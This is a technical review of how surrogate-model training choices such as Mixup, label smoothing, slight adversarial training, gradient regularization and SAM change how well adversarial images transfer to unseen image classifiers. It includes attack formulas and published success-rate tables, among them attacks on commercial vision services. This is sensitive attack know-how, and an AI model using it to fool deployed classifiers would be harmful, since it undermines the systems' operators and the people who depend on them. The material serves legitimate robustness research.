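# Benchmarks of combined surrogate training choices for transferable adversarial examples

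## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and the kinds of study that compare them

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that an image built to fool one network often fools another, even when the second network has a different number of layers or learned from different images. This property is called transferability.

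In their experiments, transfer already seemed to depend on the network used to make the images. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, images made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units, compared with 6.6% in the opposite direction. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The same table includes three linear classifiers that differ only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty rose, the error rate that their images caused in the 100-unit network went from 2% to 35.9% to 48.1%. But the average perturbation size also more than doubled, so the effects of training and perturbation size cannot be separated. Later work mostly avoids this problem by fixing the perturbation size in advance.

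Transferability matters to an attacker because the standard recipes for adversarial images need the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, and computing that gradient takes the classifier's weights. The operator of a commercial service keeps those private. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort attacks without such access into those that search with the help of the target's scores, those that search with its labels alone, and transfer attacks, which need no contact with the target while the attacker makes the images. In a transfer attack the attacker computes gradients on a classifier of their own, the surrogate model, and sends the finished images to the target model. (Some papers write "substitute" or "source" for the surrogate and "victim" for the target.)

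Attackers can get a surrogate in several ways. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes a surrogate trained on the target's answers. After 800 queries, images made with it fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes the now more common assumption that the attacker has the target's training data, or a public model trained on it, but knows nothing about the target's architecture, weights or preprocessing.

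A test of a surrogate then runs as follows. The researchers train the surrogate, take a set of clean images, run an attack on the surrogate to perturb each one, show the results to several targets and count the mistakes. For a target $G$ and a set $A$ of adversarial images with true labels $y$, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x^{adv}\in A}\mathbb{1}\left(G(x^{adv})\neq y\right),$$

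the share of images that the target gets wrong. Some studies report the average target accuracy instead, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two carry the same information for a given set of images, but papers choose the images differently. Li and colleagues use 5,000 that every target classifies correctly before the attack. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, keep images that the target already got wrong, which gives every untargeted attack some successes for free.

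### The attack formula

Most of the attacks in this literature are variations on one loop, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Write $\ell_F$ for the loss of the surrogate $F$, $x$ for the clean image and $y$ for its true label. Then

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell_F(x_t,y)\right)\right\}.$$

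For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the surrogate's loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step $\alpha$. The clipping operation keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original, a limit called the perturbation budget. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a pixel value of 100 on the usual 0 to 255 scale can end anywhere between 92 and 108. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one level per step and kept most of their experiments to budgets of 16 levels or less, which people perceive as slight noise, if at all. A single step of size $\epsilon$ gives the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

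Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop from a random starting point. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, adds uniform noise to the image before computing the first gradient, setting $x_0 = x + \mathcal{U}(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$.

Two additions to the attack loop recur in nearly every study. Momentum, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones, which steadies the direction and helps the search escape poor local maxima. The
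 second addition is to transform the image at random before computing a gradient. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) does this by resizing and padding the image, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact view of it. The loop and such additions make up the attack back-end, and any back-end can in principle run on any surrogate.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

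The loop climbs the surrogate's loss. It fools the target only if the same movement also climbs the target's loss, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, use two quantities to describe when that happens. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients on the same image:

$$\mathcal{S}(F,G;x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\rVert_2}.$$

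A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular. Typical values are small. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.141 between two ordinary networks of different architecture on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. That is still a good deal of agreement, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine of about 0.02 or less.

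Smoothness concerns the surrogate alone. It is the average, over images, of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels:

$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2 \ell_F(x,y)\right)\right].$$

The naming is awkward because a smoother model has a *smaller* $\sigma_F$. When $\sigma_F$ is small, the gradient changes little as the image moves, so a direction that was good at the clean image is still good some distance away. The effect of curvature on the loss grows with the square of that distance, so smoothness can be expected to matter more at large perturbation budgets and the initial direction more at small ones.

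Zhang and colleagues relate the two quantities through a lower bound on the probability of transfer, adapted from earlier theoretical work. On the surrogate's side, the bound depends on how often the attack fools the surrogate, its ordinary error rate, its smoothness and gradient similarity. With everything but the similarity $\mathcal{S}$ fixed, the bound has the form $C - k\sqrt{1-\mathcal{S}}$, with $C$ and $k$ positive, so it rises with similarity. It also rises as the surrogate gets smoother. Because the bound uses the worst similarity and the worst curvature over the whole data distribution, while experiments measure averages, it is better read as a reason to study these quantities than as a prediction of any success rate.

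An attacker can measure $\sigma_F$ without access to the target, but measuring $\mathcal{S}$ requires the target's gradients, which the attacker lacks.

### The training choices

The baseline in what follows is standard training, on the original images and labels with none of the additions below.

| Training choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Mixup | Blends random pairs of images pixel by pixel, and their labels in the same proportion |
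| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the two labels |
| Cutout | Blanks out a random region of each image and keeps the label |
| Label smoothing | Shifts some probability from the true class evenly onto the others |
| Small-budget adversarial training | Trains on images perturbed against the model itself, by far less than a robust model needs |
| Input-gradient regularization (IR) | Penalizes a large gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels |
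| Jacobian regularization (JR) | Penalizes a large gradient of the logits, the raw class scores, with respect to the pixels |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | Seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights move a little |
| Early stopping | Keeps the weights from a point before the end of training |
| Soft labels from a teacher | Replaces each label with the class probabilities that an already trained network assigns |

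Adversarial training and SAM have the same mathematical shape. Both minimize a worst case, one over changes to the image and the other over changes to the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon_{tr}}\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\max_{\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2\le\rho}L(\hat\theta).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network's vector of logits and $L$ is the ordinary average training loss. Finding the nearby weights with the highest loss requires too much computation, so SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ in weight space in the direction of the loss gradient and uses the gradient at that point. IR adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2$ to the loss and JR adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla_x f_\theta\rVert_F$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square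 root of the sum of the squared entries.

The training budget $\epsilon_{tr}$ is easy to confuse with the attack's budget $\epsilon$. Springer and colleagues, who call their surrogates "slightly robust", measure the training budget as the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. One of these surrogates has a budget of 0.1, whereas the defended targets in the same paper have a budget of 3. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes each value by less than a tenth of one level out of 255. The attack they then run on such a surrogate may change any value by up to 16 levels.

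Zhang and colleagues separate the methods in this list that change the surrogate's training data (Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing and adversarial training) from those that change only the training objective (IR, JR and SAM). They hypothesize that a surrogate trained on shifted data has gradients less like those of a target trained on the original data.

### Four kinds of study

Evidence about these choices comes from studies with quite different designs, and much of the apparent disagreement in the field starts there.

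Training grids hold the attack fixed and vary the surrogate. The main example, by Zhang and colleagues, covers the first eight rows of the table plus a penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights. They trained each setting from three random seeds, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The grid covers nine single choices, but its main comparison includes only two of the 36 possible pairs, SAM with IR and SAM with JR. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares fewer training choices but also varies the targets, testing adversarially and standardly trained surrogates against both kinds of target. Each cell of its table averages results over 32 surrogate–target pairs.

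Attack benchmarks compare published methods under one protocol. TA-Bench, by Li and colleagues, implements more than 30 methods and has a separate category for surrogate training. That category includes adversarial training, fine-tuning at a high learning rate to collect a series of models, and fine-tuning to obtain Bayesian surrogates, which represent a distribution over weights. Each method is tested with its own complete training recipe, so a benchmark of this kind can show which method performs best, but it does not separate the effects of the choices within a recipe. Two other benchmarks have no category for surrogate training. Wang and colleagues cover more than a hundred attacks in six classes and do not consider combinations across classes. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reimplements ten methods.

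"Bag of tricks" is a common title in machine learning for a paper that collects small adjustments and measures their effects separately and in combination. The best-known one on transferable adversarial examples is *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024), by Zhang, Yao and Wang. It changes only the attack and doesn't cover surrogate training, though its title could suggest that it does. It tunes the number of attack steps, the step size and the momentum decay, then adds a better starting value for the momentum, a step-size schedule, new image transformations and ways to attack several models at once.

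Field tests send adversarial images to commercial services. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four of them, run by Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They combined surrogate architecture, depth, pretraining and three versions of the training data (plain, augmented and adversarial) with a range of attack algorithms, for 180 settings. From 200 starting images, these produced 36,000 adversarial images for each of two tasks. The design is close to a training grid, with the realism that grids lack. However, the researchers cannot see the target's architecture, data or gradients, and a "mistake" is hard to define. For a clean picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" at 91.7% confidence and "Baseball" at 78.9%. A plain accuracy score would count that as an error, so Mao and colleagues had to extend the usual metrics.

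### Main effects and interactions

Testing whether the effects of two training choices add up requires comparing four surrogates: one trained with neither choice, two with one choice each, and one with both. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Without choice B | With choice B |
|---|---|---|
| Without choice A | 40% | 50% |
| With choice A | 55% | 58% |

Choice A adds 15 points without B and 8 with it, so its main effect is the average, 11.5 points. B adds 10 points without A and 3 with it, so its main effect is 6.5 points. If the separate gains added up, the surrogate with both choices would reach 40 + 15 + 10 = 65%. It reaches 58%, and the interaction is the difference, −7 points. An interaction of zero would mean that the gains add up, and a positive one would mean that each choice makes the other more useful.

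A combination can still be useful when its interaction is negative. Here, the surrogate with both choices is still the best of the four, and it would be worse than A alone only if it scored below 55%. A paper that reports only the baseline, one choice alone and the pair omits the result for the other choice alone, so readers can't calculate the interaction.

The second factor need not be a surrogate training choice, and the arithmetic is the same when it isn't. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) crosses the surrogate's robustness with random resizing in the attack back-end, and finds that resizing is harmful once the surrogate is robust. In *Defense That Attacks*, the second factor is how the target was trained.

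Because success rates cannot exceed 100%, adding the gains from two choices can make their interaction look negative regardless of how they affect each other. Suppose the baseline reaches 80% and each choice alone reaches 95%. Adding the gains predicts 110%, so any measured result must fall short. Another method is to compare the share of images that the target still classifies correctly. Each choice cuts this share from 20% to 5%, a factor of four, so two independent cuts of that size would leave 1.25%. A measured success rate of 98.75% therefore indicates interference on the first scale but independence on the second. This problem affects the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, where the standard surrogate already fools all four targets more than 90% of the time at a budget of 16/255. Smaller budgets leave more room to see a difference.

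Noise is the other difficulty. An interaction combines four measurements, so if each has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points. The −7 in the invented table would then be less than two standard errors from zero. Measurements in real studies can be even noisier. A few of the ImageNette averages in the grid by Zhang and colleagues have error bars of more than 10 points.

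## Training choices measured one at a time

The main source of single-choice measurements is the grid that Zhang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

### How the grid works

The grid has two halves, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNette. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate is a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained from scratch for 200 passes through a training set of 32-by-32 images. The targets are ResNet50, VGG16, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, which are also convolutional. On ImageNette, the surrogate is a ResNet50 pretrained on the full ImageNet and fine-tuned for 50 passes on 224-by-224 images. The targets are VGG16, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and Xception.

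Each training choice has a strength setting. For Mixup and CutMix it is the probability of mixing, which takes five values from 0.1 to 0.9. For Cutout it is the largest side of the blanked region, between 8 and 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and between 80 and 160 on ImageNette. Label smoothing moves 10% to 50% of the probability away from the true class. Adversarial training has seven strengths rather than five, each a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette.

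Zhang and colleagues tested IR, JR, SAM and explicit gradient regularization (ER) at five strengths each, capping the strength so that the surrogate's accuracy stayed above 90%. ER penalizes the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights.

They ran PGD on every surrogate at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They tested untargeted attacks, which succeed if the target model outputs any wrong class, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if it outputs a class the attacker picked in advance. The table gives the untargeted success rate at 8/255 against one target model per dataset and the surrogate's accuracy on clean test images, both as percentages. The success rates are averages over three random seeds, and the accuracies come from a single seed.

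| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Success against ResNet50 | ImageNette accuracy | Success against VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 79.9 | 96.7 | 28.7 |
| Mixup, mildest | 95.0 | 57.1 | 97.1 | 20.7 |
| Mixup, strongest | 96.1 | 31.3 | 97.6 | 11.5 |
| CutMix, mildest | 95.5 | 46.4 | 97.1 | 16.5 |
| CutMix, strongest | 95.9 | 19.5 | 97.7 | 8.9 |
| Cutout, mildest | 95.1 | 78.7 | 96.9 | 28.3 |
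| Cutout, strongest | 95.8 | 63.9 | 97.0 | 25.1 |
| Label smoothing, mildest | 94.8 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 13.2 |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 94.4 | 50.7 | 98.0 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial training | 94.3 | 87.8 | 96.0 | 52.1 |
| IR | 92.8 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 62.5 |
| JR | 94.5 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 68.5 |
| ER | 92.8 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 33.3 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 58.7 |

The augmentations are tested at both ends of their range, but adversarial training and the regularizers are tested at only one strength each. The directions of the effects are therefore more reliable than small differences in their size.

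### Augmentations that raise accuracy and lower transfer

Mixup at full strength gives the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier in the table, but adversarial examples made with it fool the ResNet50 target 31.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for standard training. CutMix reduces transfer further. At its strongest setting, the success rate is less than a quarter of the baseline's, and targeted success falls from 39.4% to 2.8%. Even a mixing probability of 0.1 lowers success by 23 points with Mixup and 33 with CutMix. On ImageNette, the most accurate surrogate uses the strongest label smoothing, and its success rate is about a third of the baseline's.

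Zhang and colleagues offer these results as a counterexample to the idea that surrogates that generalize better to new images also produce adversarial examples that transfer better to new models. SAM raises both accuracy and transfer, so the results don't show that accuracy itself is harmful. Across the eight targets and three budgets, the correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and its success lies between −0.26 and 0.29, so clean accuracy is almost useless for predicting how well a surrogate will transfer.

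Cutout has the mildest effect of the four augmentations. At its lowest strength, it lowers transfer to ResNet50 by 1.2 points, well inside the error bars. At its highest, the drop is 16 points on CIFAR-10 but under 4 on ImageNette. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ImageNette surrogate had already learned from whole objects when it was trained on ImageNet, so blanking out parts of them later removes little of what it learned.

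The researchers attribute the harm to reduced gradient similarity. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a standard ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target is 0.141. Cutout lowers it by 0.038, label smoothing by 0.094, CutMix by 0.105 and Mixup by 0.106, so Mixup leaves only about a quarter of the original similarity. Label smoothing, CutMix and Mixup all alter the labels, while Cutout alters only the pixels. The researchers infer that changing the labels moves the surrogate's gradients further from the target's than changing the pixels does.

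Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because CutMix and label smoothing lower the cosine by about the same amount, yet label-smoothed surrogates fool VGG16 more often at both the weakest and strongest settings (46.8% against 15.7% at the strongest). Smoothness probably accounts for the difference. Stronger label smoothing makes the surrogate steadily smoother, while CutMix mostly makes the CIFAR-10 surrogate less smooth. The extra smoothness helps but doesn't make up for the lost similarity, which may be why stronger label smoothing does slightly better than mild smoothing on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette.

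To test the account more generally, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear regression of success on smoothness and similarity for each target and budget. The two quantities together explain 69% to 92% of the variation among surrogates. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the rate at which the attack fools the surrogate itself raises the explained share by at most 5 percentage points. Against the ResNet50 target, the correlation of success with similarity falls from 0.91 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rises from 0.54 to 0.75. This is expected because smoothness matters more the further the image moves. The fit is still a correlation over one family of surrogates, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary similarity while holding smoothness constant.

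### Gradient penalties and SAM

All four regularizers improve on standard training in the table, though ER's gain of 4.6 points on ImageNette is smaller than its error bar of 9.9.

The reason for expecting IR to help is a chain of approximations. Smoothness depends on the curvature of the loss, and training against second derivatives directly would require far too much computation. Zhang and colleagues replace the matrix of second derivatives with a product of first derivatives:

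$$\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2\ell\right)\le\lVert\nabla_x^2\ell\rVert_F\approx\lVert\nabla_x\ell\,(\nabla_x\ell)^{\top}\rVert_F=\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2^2.$$

If the middle step is roughly right, a penalty on the gradient's length also holds down the largest curvature. JR gets to the same place through the logits. With logits $z_i$ and predicted probabilities $p_i$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

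$$\nabla_x\ell=\sum_i p_i\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y,$$

so when the logits hardly respond to the pixels, neither does the loss. Measurements agree with the argument: IR and JR produce the smoothest surrogates of the four, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10.

SAM acts on the weights and has a weaker effect on smoothness in pixel space, but it improves alignment more reliably. Against the VGG16 target, it raises the cosine by 0.055, compared with 0.044 for JR, 0.012 for ER and a change of −0.002 for IR. When Zhang and colleagues compared surrogates of the same architecture, only the SAM surrogates had gradients closer to those of every other kind of surrogate than the standard ones did. They suggest that this is because SAM approximates an average over many plausible sets of weights, so attacking one SAM network is somewhat like attacking an ensemble, but they call this idea intuitive and speculative.

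Neither property is better in every setting. On CIFAR-10, SAM does at least as well as IR in 11 of the 12 untargeted comparisons (four targets at three budgets) and beats JR in 11. In the targeted comparisons, it beats IR in all 12 but JR in only seven. On ImageNette the order reverses, with JR beating SAM in all 24 comparisons and IR beating it in 21. JR leads SAM by 10 points against VGG16 and by 25 against MobileNetV2 (67.6% versus 42.3%). Plain adversarial training also beats SAM against MobileNetV2 and Xception. IR's results vary a lot between seeds, with an error bar of 14 points against VGG16, so the evidence that it beats SAM on this dataset is weaker than the evidence that JR does.

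Distance doesn't seem to explain the reversal well. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has a Euclidean length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a 224-by-224 one, and a longer path should favour the smoothest surrogates. But the correlation between smoothness and success at this budget is lower on ImageNette (0.47 to 0.58) than on CIFAR-10 (0.58 to 0.70).

The change in ranking could have other explanations, because the two halves of the grid differ in much more than the images. One surrogate is a ResNet18 trained from scratch and the other is a fine-tuned ResNet50, and the learning rates differ by a factor of ten. The strength of SAM may also matter. The CIFAR-10 results use a radius $\rho$ of 0.1, the middle of the five values that the researchers trained with, while the ImageNette results use 0.2, the smallest of five values that go up to 3. The grid shows that the ranking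 of SAM, IR and JR isn't universal, but it doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

The choice of attack matters less. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, a standard set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Against ResNet50 at 8/255, standard training reaches 62.9%, the strongest CutMix 21.9%, JR 78.9%, adversarial training 80.2%, IR 85.9% and SAM 88.4%. JR falls just behind adversarial training, but each choice still helps or hurts as it did before. On ImageNette, the figures against VGG16 hardly change, and JR still leads with 67.3%.

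### The rise and fall with the adversarial training budget

Adversarial training is the only choice in the table that changes from helpful to harmful as its strength grows. Springer and colleagues, who called it "a little robustness", measured this in detail. They took ready-made ResNet50 classifiers for ImageNet with ten training budgets, from 0 (standard training) to 5. Using each one, they built targeted adversarial images from 1,000 photographs, one from every class. The attack ran for 300 steps at a budget of 16/255, with momentum, random resizing and a filter that blurs the gradient. They tested the images on eight convolutional networks and four transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches.

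For every convolutional target, success peaked at a training budget of about 0.1 and then fell. The best budget was higher for the transformers. The table shows some of the results, as percentages, for two loss functions the attacker might use. The logit loss raises the raw score of the chosen class, and cross-entropy raises its probability. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

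| Attack loss | Training budget | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Logit | 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Logit | 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 59.4 | 78.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 |

The lower half of the table is a reason for caution about the budget of 0.1, which has become something of a rule of thumb. With cross-entropy, a budget of 1 beats 0.1 on eight of the ten targets for which Springer and colleagues report both, six of them convolutional. So the best amount of robustness depends on the attack's loss function as well as the target. The gain over standard training is large in either case.

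There are two proposed explanations for the peak. Springer and colleagues base theirs on features, the patterns that a network's internal units respond to. They altered images so that the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded as it would to an unrelated photograph, then checked whether the same layer of the target did too. With VGG16 as the target, the cosine similarity between its responses to the altered image and to the photograph was 0.333 with a standard surrogate, 0.528 at a training budget of 0.1, and 0.333 again at a budget of 5.

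The proposed explanation is that two standard networks share few features, so attacks on one often exploit quirks that the other lacks. A little adversarial training removes these quirks and leaves features that every tested network uses. With much more of it, the surrogate starts to ignore fragile features that ordinary targets still rely on, so attacks computed on it don't alter those features.

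Zhang and colleagues explain the same curve with smoothness and similarity. The loss that adversarial training minimizes is the ordinary loss plus the amount by which the worst nearby image exceeds it. If the clean image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the first-order term vanishes and that excess is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon_{tr}}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2\ell\right)\epsilon_{tr}^2.$$

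Adversarial training thus implicitly penalizes curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the training budget $\epsilon_{tr}$. Where the gradient is not zero, adversarial training also adds the term $\epsilon_{tr}\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2$, which is the IR penalty with $\lambda=\epsilon_{tr}$. This fits the paper's finding that surrogates trained with adversarial training, IR and JR have gradients that agree unusually well with each other.

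Across the seven budgets, curvature dropped steeply at first and then levelled off, because a network that is already very smooth has little left to gain. Similarity to the targets declined gradually throughout. At small budgets, the surrogate therefore becomes much smoother with little loss of similarity. In the comparison with VGG16, for example, adversarial training changed the cosine similarity by only −0.002. At large budgets, smoothness barely improves while similarity keeps falling. The best training budget differs between the two datasets and also depends on the attack's budget.

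The reason similarity declines is less certain. Zhang and colleagues propose that adversarial images lie outside the set of natural-looking images, so a larger training budget moves the surrogate's training data further from the target's. They support this by analogy with the augmentations, which also shift the data and reduce similarity, but they did not isolate the unnatural images and test their effect directly. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on features, since a surrogate that does not use some of the target's features will have gradients that point in different directions from the target's.

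Both groups also found the effect on CIFAR-10. In the tests by Springer and colleagues, it was weaker there, and feature overlap peaked at smaller training budgets, mostly 0.03 to 0.05. Some shift is unsurprising, because a CIFAR-10 image has far fewer pixel values than a 224-by-224 image, and a perturbation of the same length therefore changes each value about seven times as much.

### Later evidence on robust surrogates

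Later studies mostly confirm that some robustness helps, but they add little on how much is best. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) tested a ResNet50 with a training budget of just 0.01 and found stronger targeted transfer in most cases. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) attacked a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one together. In targeted attacks, this pair reached 71.5% against a version of VGG16 and 81.1% against GoogLeNet. Pairing the standard ResNet50 with a vision transformer instead gave 56.2% and 51.6%. The two partners differ in architecture as well as training, so robustness may not account for all of the gain.

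*Defense That Attacks* provides the broadest confirmation, using three convolutional networks and a small vision transformer as surrogates. Standard targets averaged 32.9% accuracy on adversarial images from standard surrogates and 26.6% on those from adversarially trained surrogates. The benefit was several times larger against adversarially trained targets. But the study compares standard training with only one adversarial recipe, so it cannot show where transferability peaks.

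*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to AutoAttack, split the ranking into ten groups and used the models as surrogates. Robustness and transferability showed no consistent relationship, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. With only ten groups, correlations of that size could arise by chance, and a moderate relationship could also go undetected. More importantly, the study compared defended models only with each other, so it doesn't contradict a peak in transferability close to standard training. It does mean that an attacker who already has a robust surrogate shouldn't expect a more robust one to transfer better.

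High scores at the usual budget of 16/255 can also overstate true transferability. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) ran plain PGD on a robust Swin-B, a kind of vision transformer, and got an average success of 78.5% over four targets at that budget. The paper treats this result as a warning that 16/255 is too permissive, and it relies mainly on 4/255 instead. Much of the evidence for slightly robust surrogates, including the ImageNet results of Springer and colleagues, comes from the larger budget.

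### What the grid leaves out

The main grid uses two residual networks as surrogates and only convolutional networks as targets. Wang and colleagues conclude from their own benchmark that a fair evaluation needs varied convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. Zhang and colleagues ran one side experiment with transformers as surrogates, on full ImageNet at 16/255. Adversarial examples made on a standard ViT-B/16 fooled six targets between 24% and 50% of the time. Those made on a version trained with SAM fooled them between 41% and 75% of the time, although that version was four points less accurate.

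They take this as a sign that the usual training recipe limits transformers as surrogates more than the architecture does. But the comparison changes several things at once. The standard model was pretrained at large scale and then fine-tuned with Mixup and other augmentation, while the SAM model was trained from scratch without that augmentation. Mixup could account for part of the gap, given its effect on the ResNets, but the experiment does not show how much.

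Both datasets in the grid have ten classes, so an untargeted attack has only nine wrong classes available, and a targeted attack is far easier than on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The harm from label-changing augmentations could also differ when many classes resemble each other, as ImageNet's dog breeds do. Nobody has repeated the full grid at that scale, probably in part because training several hundred ImageNet classifiers takes so much compute.

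Every surrogate on a given dataset also has the same batch size, peak learning rate, schedule and number of epochs, and SAM is the only change to the optimizer. Settings that suit standard training may not suit Mixup or a strong gradient penalty, so some of the measured differences could reflect how well each choice fits the shared settings. The study also reports no results for varying the learning rate or weight decay, which any attacker who trains a surrogate has to set.

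## Combinations that add up and combinations that interfere

SAM and the two input penalties, IR and JR, were the strongest single choices in the grid. Zhang and colleagues also trained surrogates that combine SAM with each penalty. They report these pairs alongside the single choices and the standard baseline, so a reader can calculate the interaction between SAM and each penalty.

### The reasoning behind the pairs

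Zhang and colleagues wanted a smooth surrogate whose gradients resemble the target's. IR and JR gave the smoothest surrogates, and SAM gave the ones with the most similar gradients, so the researchers expected the two kinds of training to complement each other. To judge similarity without access to a target, they relied on their comparison of networks with the same architecture, assuming that a surrogate that agrees well with most of these networks will also agree with an unfamiliar target.

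They defend this step with the triangle inequality for angles. If $F$ is the surrogate, $H$ one of the comparison networks and $G$ the target, then

$$\angle(F,G)\le\angle(F,H)+\angle(H,G).$$

This bound guarantees very little at realistic angles. The cosine of 0.141 between two standard networks of different architecture is an angle of about 82 degrees, so the bound is below 90 degrees only if $F$ and $H$ are within 8 degrees of each other. The later measurements against VGG16, where SAM and JR both raise the cosine, are better support.

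A regression of success on smoothness and similarity explained 69% to 92% of the variance, which supports combining these two properties. The case for using both measures is clearest with DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where similarity alone accounts for 34% of the variance, smoothness alone for 49%, and both together for 77%.

Such a close fit is limited evidence that the formula can distinguish among the best surrogates. Success against a single target can range from about 20% with strong CutMix to 98% with SAM, so a formula that only separates bad surrogates from good ones will reproduce most of that variance. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to the surrogates it describes and did not use it to predict the success of new ones.

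More importantly for combinations, the regression has no terms for the training choices. Two choices might raise similarity through the same mechanism, in which case using both would raise it by less than the sum of their separate gains. Even if the two properties had a perfect linear relation to success, finding out whether the gains from two choices add up would still require training a surrogate with both.

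### SAM with Jacobian regularization

The table gives untargeted success rates (%) at the smallest budget, 4/255, where they can rise the most before reaching 100%. Interactions are in percentage points.

| Target | Standard | SAM | JR | SAM + JR | Interaction | IR | SAM + IR | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet50 | 54.3 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 83.1 | −12.9 | 62.3 | 64.7 | −19.4 |
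| CIFAR-10: VGG16 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 70.1 | −17.7 | 55.6 | 58.2 | −19.4 |
| CIFAR-10: InceptionV3 | 53.6 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 79.4 | −14.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 | −19.0 |
| CIFAR-10: DenseNet121 | 70.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 | 91.5 | −10.4 | 63.7 | 65.4 | −16.1 |
| ImageNette: VGG16 | 11.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 | 32.7 | −5.2 | 21.0 | 26.9 | −5.7 |
| ImageNette: DenseNet121 | 17.5 | 29.7 | 37.3 | 46.3 | −3.2 | 31.7 | 39.8 | −4.1 |
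| ImageNette: MobileNetV2 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 21.7 | 28.1 | +1.2 | 18.5 | 24.3 | +0.6 |
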